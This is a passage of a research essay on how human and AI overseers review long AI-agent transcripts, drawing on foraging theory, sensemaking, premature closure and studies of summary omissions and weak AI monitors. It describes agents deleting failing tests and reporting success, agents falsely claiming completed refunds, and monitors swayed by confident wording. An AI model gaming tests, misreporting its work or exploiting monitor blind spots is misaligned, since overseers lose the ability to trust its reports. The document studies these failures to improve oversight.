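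*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that largely settles whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw the normal Google results. (The rest used a conversational search mode, and many dropped out.) On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, against 0.61 for people who had it hidden. They clicked on no outside site in 72% of these searches, against 54%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The April draft put the reduction in clicks at 38%, and a July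 abstract (Agarwal, 2026) put it at 39.8%.

The drop in clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. For searches with the overview in that position, people clicked an average of 0.32 times when it was shown and 0.60 times when it was hidden. When its position was lower down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 times without it. Google chooses the position, so differences between the searches may explain some of this contrast, but it fits the theory that people read in order and stop when they have enough information.

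Results from specialist search are less clear. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 participants averaged 3.83 clicks on search results when they saw an AI summary and 4.67 when they didn't. The reduction came from topics they already knew. On assigned topics, they clicked slightly more with the summary (3.81 against 3.36). The spread between participants was about as large as the averages, so these differences may be due to chance. Participants also rarely expanded the summary beyond the four lines initially visible, which suggests that an overseer may not read even a summary to the end.

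The searchers may have chosen well. If a summary correctly answers the question, opening the source adds little, and under foraging theory it makes sense to move on. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were equally satisfied with and without the overviews, though they could have been satisfied with wrong answers. Overseers face a different problem, because what they most need to find may be what the summary left out. Although the search evidence shows that a summary makes people less likely to open the source, it doesn't establish how often overseers should open it.

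### Where overseers differ from foragers

The theory's equations use real gains, but people act on the gains they perceive. An animal that misjudges a patch goes hungry and soon learns from it, while an overseer who misjudges a transcript usually doesn't feel the harm, because it falls on someone else or appears months later. The overseer therefore gets little of the feedback that would bring perceived gains closer to real ones.

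Overseers also have duties. A forager can go wherever the expected gain is highest, but a regulator or employer may require an auditor to read a file that seems unlikely to contain anything useful. The theory can account for this by counting a completed check as part of the gain, since value depends on the task. But then the analyst has to decide how much the check is worth, and almost any behaviour will fit some choice of value. The theory is more useful for describing the incentives that work against a duty. If a rule requires staff to open ten transcripts a day regardless of their summaries, doing so will feel like a waste of time on most days, and people will be tempted to skim.

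Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose that one in 10,000 dull-looking transcripts hides a disaster in the making. If catching it is worth 1,000 units, the possibility adds only 0.1 unit to the expected value of opening each dull-looking transcript, too little to change what the overseer does. If catching it is worth a million units, the possibility adds 100, and the overseer should stop reading summaries and open transcripts all day. The decision depends on a value that nobody can estimate well. Overseers can't learn the frequency from experience either, because reading 10,000 transcripts at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and would turn up one such case on average.

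Foraging research offers a better model for this problem than the average rate. Pirolli and Card note that people hunt in groups when finding food is very uncertain, accepting a lower average return to reduce the risk of going several days without food. They saw professional market analysts do something similar, passing useful items to one another so that the group was less likely to miss something important. An oversight team could make the same tradeoff by having some members read the transcripts ranked last. Those members would find less per hour than their colleagues, so a manager who judged everyone by that measure would soon end the arrangement.

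Pirolli and Card describe the models as showing what would be advantageous in a given environment, and expect real people to settle for good enough. The exact threshold of ten units is therefore less reliable than the direction it moves when the queue grows or the summaries change.

### From foraging to farming

Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that generative AI is making the foraging account out of date. Foragers move between sources that other people have made. People using a language model can plant a prompt, grow an answer through further requests, weed out errors and harvest the result in whatever form they want. Azzopardi and Roegiest compare this change to the shift from hunting and gathering to agriculture, and predict that farming will increasingly displace foraging as the main way people deal with information.

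What people currently do looks more mixed. In *The New Shape of Search* (2026), Iannelli and Ai, who work for a company called Scrunch AI, linked people's use of conversational assistants to their other browsing in February 2026. In 34.1% of sessions that included an assistant, they saw no visit to a search engine or any other website. The same users went no further than the search engine in 19.5% of their search sessions. Staying inside the assistant is therefore common, but about two-thirds of assistant sessions still included a visit to a search engine or another website. The researchers warn that staying inside the assistant doesn't show that people got what they needed, and people may bring different kinds of question to an assistant than to a search engine.

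Farming is useful to an overseer because asking a question takes little time. If a summary suggests that a transcript is worth 6 units, the overseer can ask whether the agent disabled any checks. If that takes a minute and the answer is yes, the expected value rises to 40 units and the transcript is worth opening. This gives the overseer some control over the scent, if they think to ask and the model answers correctly.

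The comparison with farming doesn't fit evidence. A farmer can grow whatever the soil supports, but an overseer wants to know what an agent did last Tuesday, which the transcript already records. A model can write a fluent account of the run even if the account is wrong. To find the errors, the overseer has to go back to the transcript, which takes 30 minutes each time.

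## How do people reach a conclusion from what they have read, and why do some stop too early?

An overseer who has opened a transcript still has to decide what happened in it. Researchers call this sensemaking, in which people gather material and fit it to an explanation, and each changes the other. Much of what they know about it comes from studies of office workers and intelligence analysts, though much of the research on stopping too early comes from medicine.

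### Three accounts of sensemaking

*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) describes a Xerox team designing a training course on laser printers. The course had to cover 21 printers, each with 300 to 6,000 pages of documentation. The team designed a form for recording each printer's parts, functions and faults, spent months filling it in, then used a program to find what the printers had in common. The first form didn't work, and the team made three major revisions. One version was so ambiguous that two people could reasonably have recorded the same printer in quite different ways.

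Russell and colleagues call material that doesn't fit the form residue, and residue is what makes people change the form. They call the whole cycle a learning loop. Its costs add up as

C_total = C_FR + C_IE + C_FD + C_TT,

where C_FR is the cost of finding a representation (here, the form), C_IE of filling it in, C_FD of finding the data, and C_TT of the task that all this was for. In the printer project, extracting and recording data took over 75% of the time. An AI curator cuts the largest of these costs, which frees time for the others. But filling in the forms was also how the team learned that the forms were wrong. An overseer who receives a finished timeline saves the labour and may lose the residue with it.

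Pirolli and Card, who co-wrote that study, developed it in 2005 into a model of how intelligence analysts work. As *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) describes the model, an analyst gathers sources, puts promising material in a "shoebox", moves extracts into an evidence file, arranges them in a schema such as a timeline, forms a hypothesis and finally presents it. The early stages make up a foraging loop and the later ones a sensemaking loop. Work in each loop affects the other. For example, an analyst drawing up a timeline may notice a gap and go back to the sources.

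Pirolli and Card also looked for ways technology could help analysts. According to Rojo's lecture slides on their paper, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, one way was to cut the time spent scanning documents, for example with automatic summaries. Another was to direct more of the analyst's attention to evidence that doesn't fit, because people tend to ignore it. A summary that leaves out such evidence would save scanning time but make the evidence harder for the analyst to notice.

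The model explains little about where hypotheses come from, a criticism that *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) repeats. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues addressed this more directly in their data-frame theory. A frame is a story or mental model that a person uses to judge which facts matter. A few facts suggest a frame, which then determines what else the person notices and counts as data. When something doesn't fit, the person may question the frame, replace it, or keep it by explaining the misfit away.

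In Pirolli and Card's model, people form a hypothesis near the end of the process, while in Klein's they use a frame to interpret information from the first few facts onward. If Klein's model is right, the title of a flagged transcript may be enough to supply that frame.

### One suspicious transcript, stage by stage

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which deletes two failing tests and reports that all tests now pass, does this during a 900-step run to speed up a shop's refund software. The tests may have been out of date, or they may have caught a real fault. The table shows how an invented reviewer would go through Pirolli and Card's stages, first without a curator and then with one that does as much as possible.

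| Stage | Reviewer working alone | With an AI curator |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Opens the log | The curator reads the log |
| Shoebox | Sets aside 60 steps that involve the tests | The curator picks 12 steps |
| Evidence file | Copies out the deletion and both error messages | The curator writes "removed two outdated tests" |
| Schema | Draws a timeline of edits and test results | The curator supplies a timeline headed "Clean-up" |
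| Hypothesis | Compares "outdated tests" with "real fault" | The curator proposes "routine maintenance" |
| Presentation | Writes a finding | The curator drafts a finding for approval |

The reviewer working alone pauses partway down the column because one error message shows a negative refund, which is hard to blame on an outdated test. The reviewer goes back to the log, searches for changes to the refund calculation, and finds that the agent swapped two figures 200 steps earlier. The reviewer adds this edit to the timeline, where it falls between the last time the tests passed and the first time they failed.

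With the curator, the reviewer starts at the last stage, and nothing there prompts a return to the earlier ones, even though the full log can still be opened with one click. The reviewer reads "removed two outdated tests" and has no reason to search for changes to the refund calculation, because the error message that would have raised the question isn't in the evidence file. The timeline shows phases of work, so the reviewer can't see which edit came just before the failures.

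An AI curator may form hypotheses while it is still extracting facts. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, gave GPT-4 ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot and found that it tended to do this. When simply asked for hypotheses, it covered 10 of the 15 in the answer key, six of them in full, but it mentioned only six relevant facts, none in full. Crowd workers in an earlier study had recorded 17 facts in full but reached only four of the hypotheses. When the researchers made GPT-4 work step by step, it covered nine facts but only three hypotheses in full.

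GPT-4 is several generations old and this was a single small dataset, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But the risk they illustrate doesn't depend on a model's ability. If a curator settles on an explanation before choosing the evidence, a reviewer who checks the explanation against that evidence will usually find that the two match.

### Premature closure

Medical researchers define premature closure in two ways. The glossary in *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) describes it as ending the diagnostic process before obtaining all relevant information. By that standard almost every diagnosis is premature, since no doctor orders every relevant test. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) defines it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. This definition is easier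 to apply because it depends only on whether a reasonable alternative was still open.

Graber and colleagues traced the causes of 100 diagnostic errors involving doctors in internal medicine. Most of the errors had several causes. Problems in the organisation of care, such as poor communication, contributed to 65 of them, and problems in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74. The most common single cause was a problem in thinking called premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause.

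The study doesn't show how often stopping early leads to an error, because it included only wrong diagnoses. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives a typical estimate that 10–15% of diagnoses are wrong, so most are right, and doctors surely reach many of those quickly. If doctors stopped early in 40% of their wrong diagnoses and 40% of their right ones, we couldn't use early stopping to tell which diagnoses were wrong. Hindsight bias is also a risk, since a short search looks careless once the reviewer knows that the diagnosis was wrong.

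Intelligence analysts also stop too early. For *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999) gave ten professional analysts about 2,000 reports and asked them to explain why the Ariane 501 rocket's first flight failed and what effects the failure had. The analysts added keywords until they had a manageable set of documents, then mostly stayed within it. All ten missed some of the nine best documents. Four analysts who found and relied on some of these read more, took longer and made fewer inaccurate statements than four who did not. The researchers attributed this to persistence more than skill. But the analysts chose how long to read, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

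The analysts generally stopped when they could answer every part of the question, and said they would have done more for an important audience. One was very confident because "everybody agrees". But some early reports about the rocket were later overturned, and sources from the same week can agree on something that turns out to be false. None of them based their confidence on whether they had found the latest updates. A reviewer of a long agent run can make the same mistake, because step 700 may undo what step 300 achieved.

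### Anchoring, confirmation bias, need for closure and satisficing

Writers often conflate premature closure with several related ideas. MDedge's *Failure to diagnose* distinguishes some of them, citing a 2003 article by the emergency physician Pat Croskerry. Anchoring means fixating on one aspect of a case, and confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports a preferred diagnosis while ignoring evidence against it.

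Need for closure, a concept associated with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, is the desire for a definite answer. According to Wang's summary in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), this desire can drive people to search before they reach a judgement and to protect it afterwards. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on the psychology of analysis, warned that intelligence analysts often choose hypotheses this way.

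| Term | What it describes | In the refund case, the reviewer … |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | The search ends too early | closes the case without reading the error messages |
| Anchoring | One early feature gets too much weight | interprets every later step as part of a "Clean-up" |
| Confirmation bias | The search is one-sided | looks only for signs that the tests were outdated |
| Need for closure | A motive for wanting an answer | can't bear to leave the case open overnight |
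| Satisficing | A rule for choosing an answer | accepts "routine maintenance" because it covers the facts |

The last four can all lead to premature closure, but they don't always. A reviewer may be anchored and still keep reading, or may have no bias and close a case too early because the shift is over. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause will therefore do little. For example, training against confirmation bias won't help a reviewer who has four minutes per case.

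### When is it an error to stop early?

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, give an exact test, which they built to study how AI models diagnose patients. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses, and the evidence arrives one item at a time. The sufficiency boundary is

t* = min{t : C(t) = {y*}},

where C(t) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the evidence up to item t, and y* is the correct diagnosis. In words, t* is the first moment at which only the right answer is left. An answer before t* is premature even if it is correct, because the model was guessing. Continuing to wait after t* is also an error.

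In the refund case, the deletion and the claim that all tests pass are consistent with both explanations. Closing the case at that point would be premature, whichever explanation was true.

Real overseers don't have a list of ten candidates with the right one among them, so they can't locate t*. They can, however, name the strongest rival that fits everything they have read. If they can't think of one, or if the rival wouldn't change what they do, they can stop. Otherwise it is worth looking further when

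p × L > c,

where p is the chance that another look would overturn the current explanation, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of looking, including whatever else the reviewer could have done with the time.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the error messages reveal a real fault, and that a missed fault in the refund software would take 50 hours to fix. Reading the messages takes 15 minutes and saves five hours on average, so closing the case without reading them is a mistake. If the tests instead checked the colour of a button, and a fault would take half an hour to fix, reading the messages would save only three minutes on average. Closing the case would then be sensible, even if the button later turned out to be the wrong colour.

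The weakness of this test is that reviewers estimate p, the chance of a real fault, based on how they already interpret the situation. A reviewer who has accepted "routine maintenance" as the explanation will set p near zero and calculate that they should stop looking.

### Does an early AI explanation fix the frame?

Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that an AI system can lead people to settle on a conclusion too early. People's understanding starts out vague, and the system may offer a clear account before they have formed their own. In a criminal investigation, for example, it might fill gaps in the chain of evidence with assumptions, then present the result in a confident tone or a neat diagram. But Cheng and Houben also give a reason to doubt that people will simply accept the AI's account. They infer from earlier studies that people tend to distrust algorithms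 when a bad decision would have serious consequences. Overseers usually deal with decisions of that kind.

Their workshop paper is an argument without an experiment. To support the claim that early insights narrow people's focus, they cite Goyal and Fussell (2016), *Effects of Sensemaking Translucence on Distributed Collaborative Analysis*, an experiment that compared two interfaces for pairs of people solving a crime. It did not compare pairs who heard a partner's theory early with pairs who heard it late, so it is better evidence for a remedy than for the narrowing itself.

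The intelligence researcher Debora Pfaff makes a similar argument in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Pfaff is concerned that AI now acts "upstream" of analysis, affecting how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. Pfaff recommends recording which parts of a product came from AI, using several models, and requiring devil's advocacy. This article is also an argument and reports no test of the claim or the recommendations.

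The experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work. Wang describes a study by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which writers' ideas were closer to a language model's suggestions when they used the model from the start than when they first worked alone. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found that people using an AI image generator became more fixated on an initial example. But Wu, Kim and Lin (2026) found that AI help in formulating a strategic problem led people to consider more alternatives, while making their strategy less focused.

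These experiments are reasonable evidence that seeing AI material early shapes the ideas people produce. They don't show that it leads overseers to accept a false account of a transcript. Unlike a writer with an idea, an overseer can check an explanation against a record that could prove it wrong. Whether overseers do check depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to use an aid's output in place of one's own search.

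Wang adds that even a correct answer can end an inquiry too soon. Suppose the curator tells the reviewer, accurately, that deleting tests breaks company rules. The reviewer records a violation and stops investigating. The swapped figures stay in the refund software, and the reviewer cannot know what another ten minutes of investigation would have found.

### Language models settle too early as well

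An early explanation from an AI system is more worrying when the system hasn't waited for enough evidence, and tests in medicine suggest that models often don't wait. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. The instructions allowed the models to abstain, but on average they still picked a wrong answer about 70% of the time.

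On open-ended questions that lacked necessary information, the models committed to an answer too soon in 5–36% of cases that sounded urgent and 73–96% of cases that sounded harmless. This pattern would be bad in a curator, since the transcripts that reviewers miss are mostly the ones that sound harmless. A prompt urging caution reduced wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions from about 70% to 48%. For four of the five models, it lowered accuracy on questions that did have a right answer by only about one percentage point.

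Feng and colleagues tested nine models on 1,050 cases. The smallest answered before the sufficiency boundary 99% of the time. Larger and newer models did so less often, though many then waited too long or never answered. Letting models reason at length made the results worse. All seven models tested this way answered early in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. In cases that models had answered too early, delaying the answers until the boundary raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points. Three AI models set the boundaries, though the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. The nine models tested did not include the strongest available.

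AI agents can also settle on a conclusion too early when they investigate a problem. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven models scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on a diagnostic task when they were given the predictions of the competing explanations. When they had to run the investigation live, they scored between 0.09 and 0.58. One agent committed to a wrong diagnosis and only afterwards, in its 22nd experiment, ran a test that clearly refuted it. The diagnosis predicted 0.79, and the result was 0.60. A reviewer who read only the agent's conclusion would have missed the refutation in its log.

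*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports that repeated runs of an agent can look equally stable whether the agent is correct or confidently wrong, so running it again doesn't settle whether its answer is right. Similarly, if five explanations of a transcript agree, they may all contain the same early mistake.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If an early AI explanation shapes how a reviewer frames a problem, showing it later might help. The study by Qin and colleagues supports this for writers, whose ideas stayed more independent when they worked alone first. But more independent ideas aren't necessarily more accurate, and a reviewer's own first impression can lock in a framing just as an AI explanation can.

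Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people making nutrition decisions with an AI system's help. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait for it. These features reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

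Teaching people to interrupt themselves has worked less well. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) trained medical students in cognitive forcing strategies, which are mental routines for catching their own biases, and found no reduction in diagnostic errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the two results suggest building the pause into the review tool instead of relying on reviewers to remember it.

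The tool could show the overseer a short sample of raw log entries and ask for a one-line explanation before it reveals the curator's. The tool has to pick the entries at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every error message". If the curator picked them, the overseer's explanation would still depend on the curator's selection.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's remedy for satisficing was analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, sets them against the evidence in a table, and tries to eliminate explanations instead of confirming one. Evidence that fits every explanation counts for nothing. The refund case would look like this:

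| Evidence | Tests were outdated | Tests caught a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted two tests | Fits | Fits |
| All remaining tests pass | Fits | Fits |
| A refund came out negative | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The tests failed only after the refund calculation changed | Fits poorly | Fits |

The curator's summary contained only the information in the first two rows. A reviewer who filled in the table from the summary would see that nothing in the summary distinguishes between the explanations, and would have a reason to open the log.

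In trials, the method has done less well than this example suggests. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, but mainly among people with no professional experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those taught the method didn't follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias was mixed. It may also have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. One plausible reason is that the table gives equal space to strong and weak evidence, and the analyst still has to judge how well each item fits.

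Goyal and Fussell had more success with a lighter version. Their 20 pairs of students looked for a serial killer among about 40 suspects. Half the pairs had an extra window for recording hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. They also had a display that showed which suspects they had discussed, with blank figures for others they might have missed. These pairs found significantly more clues and were better at identifying the killer. But they rated their interface as less useful than the other pairs rated the standard one, so a company that chose its review tools by user satisfaction might reject the better one. The experiment tested the window and the display together, so we can't tell which helped.

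An AI curator could do some of this work by presenting rival explanations alongside its preferred one. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a system that can stop when its component models agree on a diagnosis and no concrete rival is left to challenge, but not merely because its confidence has passed a threshold. If it runs out of questions before eliminating every rival, it still gives a diagnosis but keeps the unresolved alternatives in its trace. With a curator like this, a reviewer of the refund run would see "real fault in the refund calculation, not ruled out" below "routine maintenance" and would know what to look for in the log.

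## What do AI summaries leave out or change?

In the refund example, the reviewer missed a fault because the curator had left out one error message. Several research groups have compared real AI summaries with their sources to measure how often they omit or change such details.

### Why rare events drop out

The same short summary can accurately describe many different long runs. If an agent deletes some tests, "The agent tidied the test suite and all tests pass" is true whether those tests were outdated or had caught a real fault.

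A summary meant to convey the gist of a run covers each part roughly in proportion to the work it involved. The edit that swapped two figures in the refund calculation was one step in 900, so a summary could omit it and still cover 99.9% of the steps.

Information theory suggests weighting events by how unexpected they are to the reader. Learning that something happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability the reader gave it beforehand. If half of all runs involve editing tests, learning that this one did provides one bit. If one run in 1,000 changes how refunds are calculated without anyone asking, learning of that change provides about ten bits. An overseer who knows what the agent was supposed to do can guess most of the gist, and needs a summary mainly for what they couldn't have guessed. A developer can tell the curator to report anything unusual, but this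 helps only with events the curator recognises as unusual.

Fluent writing can make readers less likely to suspect that a summary has omitted or changed something. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, alongside summaries written by people. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human ones for coherence. The models' summaries were longer, so lack of space doesn't explain their lower informativeness scores.

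Strong models can omit information even when they get nothing wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test in which models answered questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, but both left information out, and the models tested tended to omit the same information. A second model's summary may therefore not supply what the first left out.

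### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also report a finding but drop the conditions attached to it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular people into a claim about people in general, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug effective and safe, without mentioning the dose or the 26 weeks.

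The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts and how many of the summaries contained at least one such broad conclusion. The second column of figures is for a prompt with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

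Across all the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes their output less random, reduced the odds by 76%. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the full articles as in summaries that experts had written for doctors.

These figures count lost limits, which are not always errors. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" was enough to count, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. But the lost limit may be what an overseer most needs to know. Suppose an agent asked permission before 11 of its 12 file deletions. "The agent asks permission before deleting files" is a fair description of its habits, but it omits the one deletion the agent made without asking.

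One possible cause is that models misread general statements in their sources. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may interpret an unqualified scientific claim more broadly than the scientists who made it.

The models in the 2025 test are now well out of date. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems on a related problem. They call a claim smoothed if it is stronger or broader than the report's cited sources justify. Depending on the set of questions, 23–32% of the main claims were materially smoothed or worse in reports by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, compared with 45–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The systems had to find and combine many sources, which is a different task from the earlier one, and an AI judge scored the results. Claude models had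 overgeneralised least in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but did worse than the GPT models here, so a model that summarises single documents well may still overstate what many documents show.

### AI judges and missing facts

A company might use a second AI system to check its summaries, but research in medicine suggests that this catches false statements much better than omissions. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, and a common safeguard is an AI judge, a model that compares the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges detect missing information. This matters because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits of AI-written notes.

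Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact, such as an allergy, from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They then tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether they checked only accuracy or completeness as well, gave a verdict or a score, and ran once or eight times.

The judges ranked the flawed note below the accurate one in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. These figures count a tie as half, and guessing would score 50%. In practice, a judge sees only one note, with no accurate copy for comparison. Two of the eight versions flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of complete notes. The other six flagged fewer than 10% of either kind.

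The researchers tried five kinds of remedy. They changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many times it ran and how they worded the prompt, and they used a program that rewrites prompts automatically. These changes mostly made the judge more or less likely to flag any note, but not much better at telling which notes were incomplete. The prompt for one judge, which the researchers' company uses in production, included the line "omissions are NOT errors", but deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes.

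Fox and colleagues think the judges miss omissions because a missing fact leaves no sentence in the note to check, which is also why citations don't reveal omissions. Detection improved when the researchers had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scoring judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
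| Yes-or-no judge, run eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best usable method missed 63% of the notes with omissions. The separate check worked only when the researchers didn't average its results. Each transcript yielded about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the share that a note covered. That share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off, with the same rate of false alarms. An overall quality score for summaries of agent runs could hide a serious omission in the same way.

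Physicians may not share the judges' particular weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The comparison is tentative, because checking a message differs from checking a note and Fox and colleagues ran no human test of their own. People also leave things out when they write. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes by clinicians and found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one, though a concise note can reasonably omit some of what a patient said.

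If the results carry over to agent logs, a company that adds an AI judge to its summariser will correct many false statements but few omissions. Overseers who checked sentences in the summaries against the log would then find almost all of them accurate, and might wrongly conclude that the summaries were complete.

### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's summary of its own work may be plainly false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs in which AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests and a database showed what each agent had done. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36%) they claimed success in their closing message. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund.

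False claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checks may discourage false reports, but Advani had only one setting with them, so something else about the telecom tasks could explain the difference.

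On a second set of tasks, agents built on older models recorded either success or failure in a database when they finished. In 76% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. This result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the wording of a message.

The 616 false reports amounted to about 6% of all the customer-service runs. Someone who believed every closing message would therefore usually be right, and would have little reason to start checking.

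AI judges were poor at spotting the false reports, even though most versions of the test gave them the full transcript. When given one false report of success and one true one, the best judge rated the false one more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the judges exactly what the task required made little difference. They tended to treat confident language as a sign that the agent had finished the job, much as Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Claude's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

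A simple program trained on the words in past transcripts did much better. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may narrow the gap. Both methods can also be deceived, because rewriting honest reports of failure in a confident style changed their verdicts in about 20–25% of cases. For important tasks, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the state of the system, which here means looking for the refund in the database.

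### Missing a problem with the evidence in view

Many of the judges in these two studies failed with all the relevant text in front of them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measured how often this happens when AI monitors review software work. They used three tests:

- **Missing requirements:** The researchers deleted requirements from a task document. The monitor had to work out which important behaviours of the program the document no longer specified.
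- **Swapped behaviour:** They changed a program so that it still passed its tests but no longer did what the document described. The monitor had to find the changes.
- **Real sessions:** They cut off records of real coding sessions just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that the user would want to check.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the monitor had opened the right file, whether what it read included the relevant passage, and whether it had misjudged that passage. They assigned the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. The table adds up their results for three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. For swapped behaviour, it covers only failures to locate the change.

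| Test | Failures | Right file not opened | File opened, passage not shown | Passage shown but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 893 | 91 (10%) | 110 (12%) | 692 (77%) |
| Swapped behaviour | 471 | 37 (8%) | 85 (18%) | 349 (74%) |
| Real sessions | 171 | – | 0 | 171 (100%) |

In 79% of all these failures, the monitor had the relevant evidence in view. Selecting and presenting the evidence perfectly would have prevented at most the other 21%, and probably fewer, because the monitor could still have misjudged what it saw. In the invented example of 100,000 transcripts, by contrast, 40 of the 55 missed problems never appeared in anything the reviewers read. After a real incident, investigators should find out whether the reviewer was shown the evidence before they blame the curator. If it was shown, a filter that passes more material may not help.

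The exact share is unlikely to apply to human overseers or to much longer records. Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors, and the real sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens. The monitors received each of these sessions as a single input, which left little chance of a selection error. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues examined had almost 13 million tokens. Choosing what to show from a record that long is harder and probably accounts for more of the misses.

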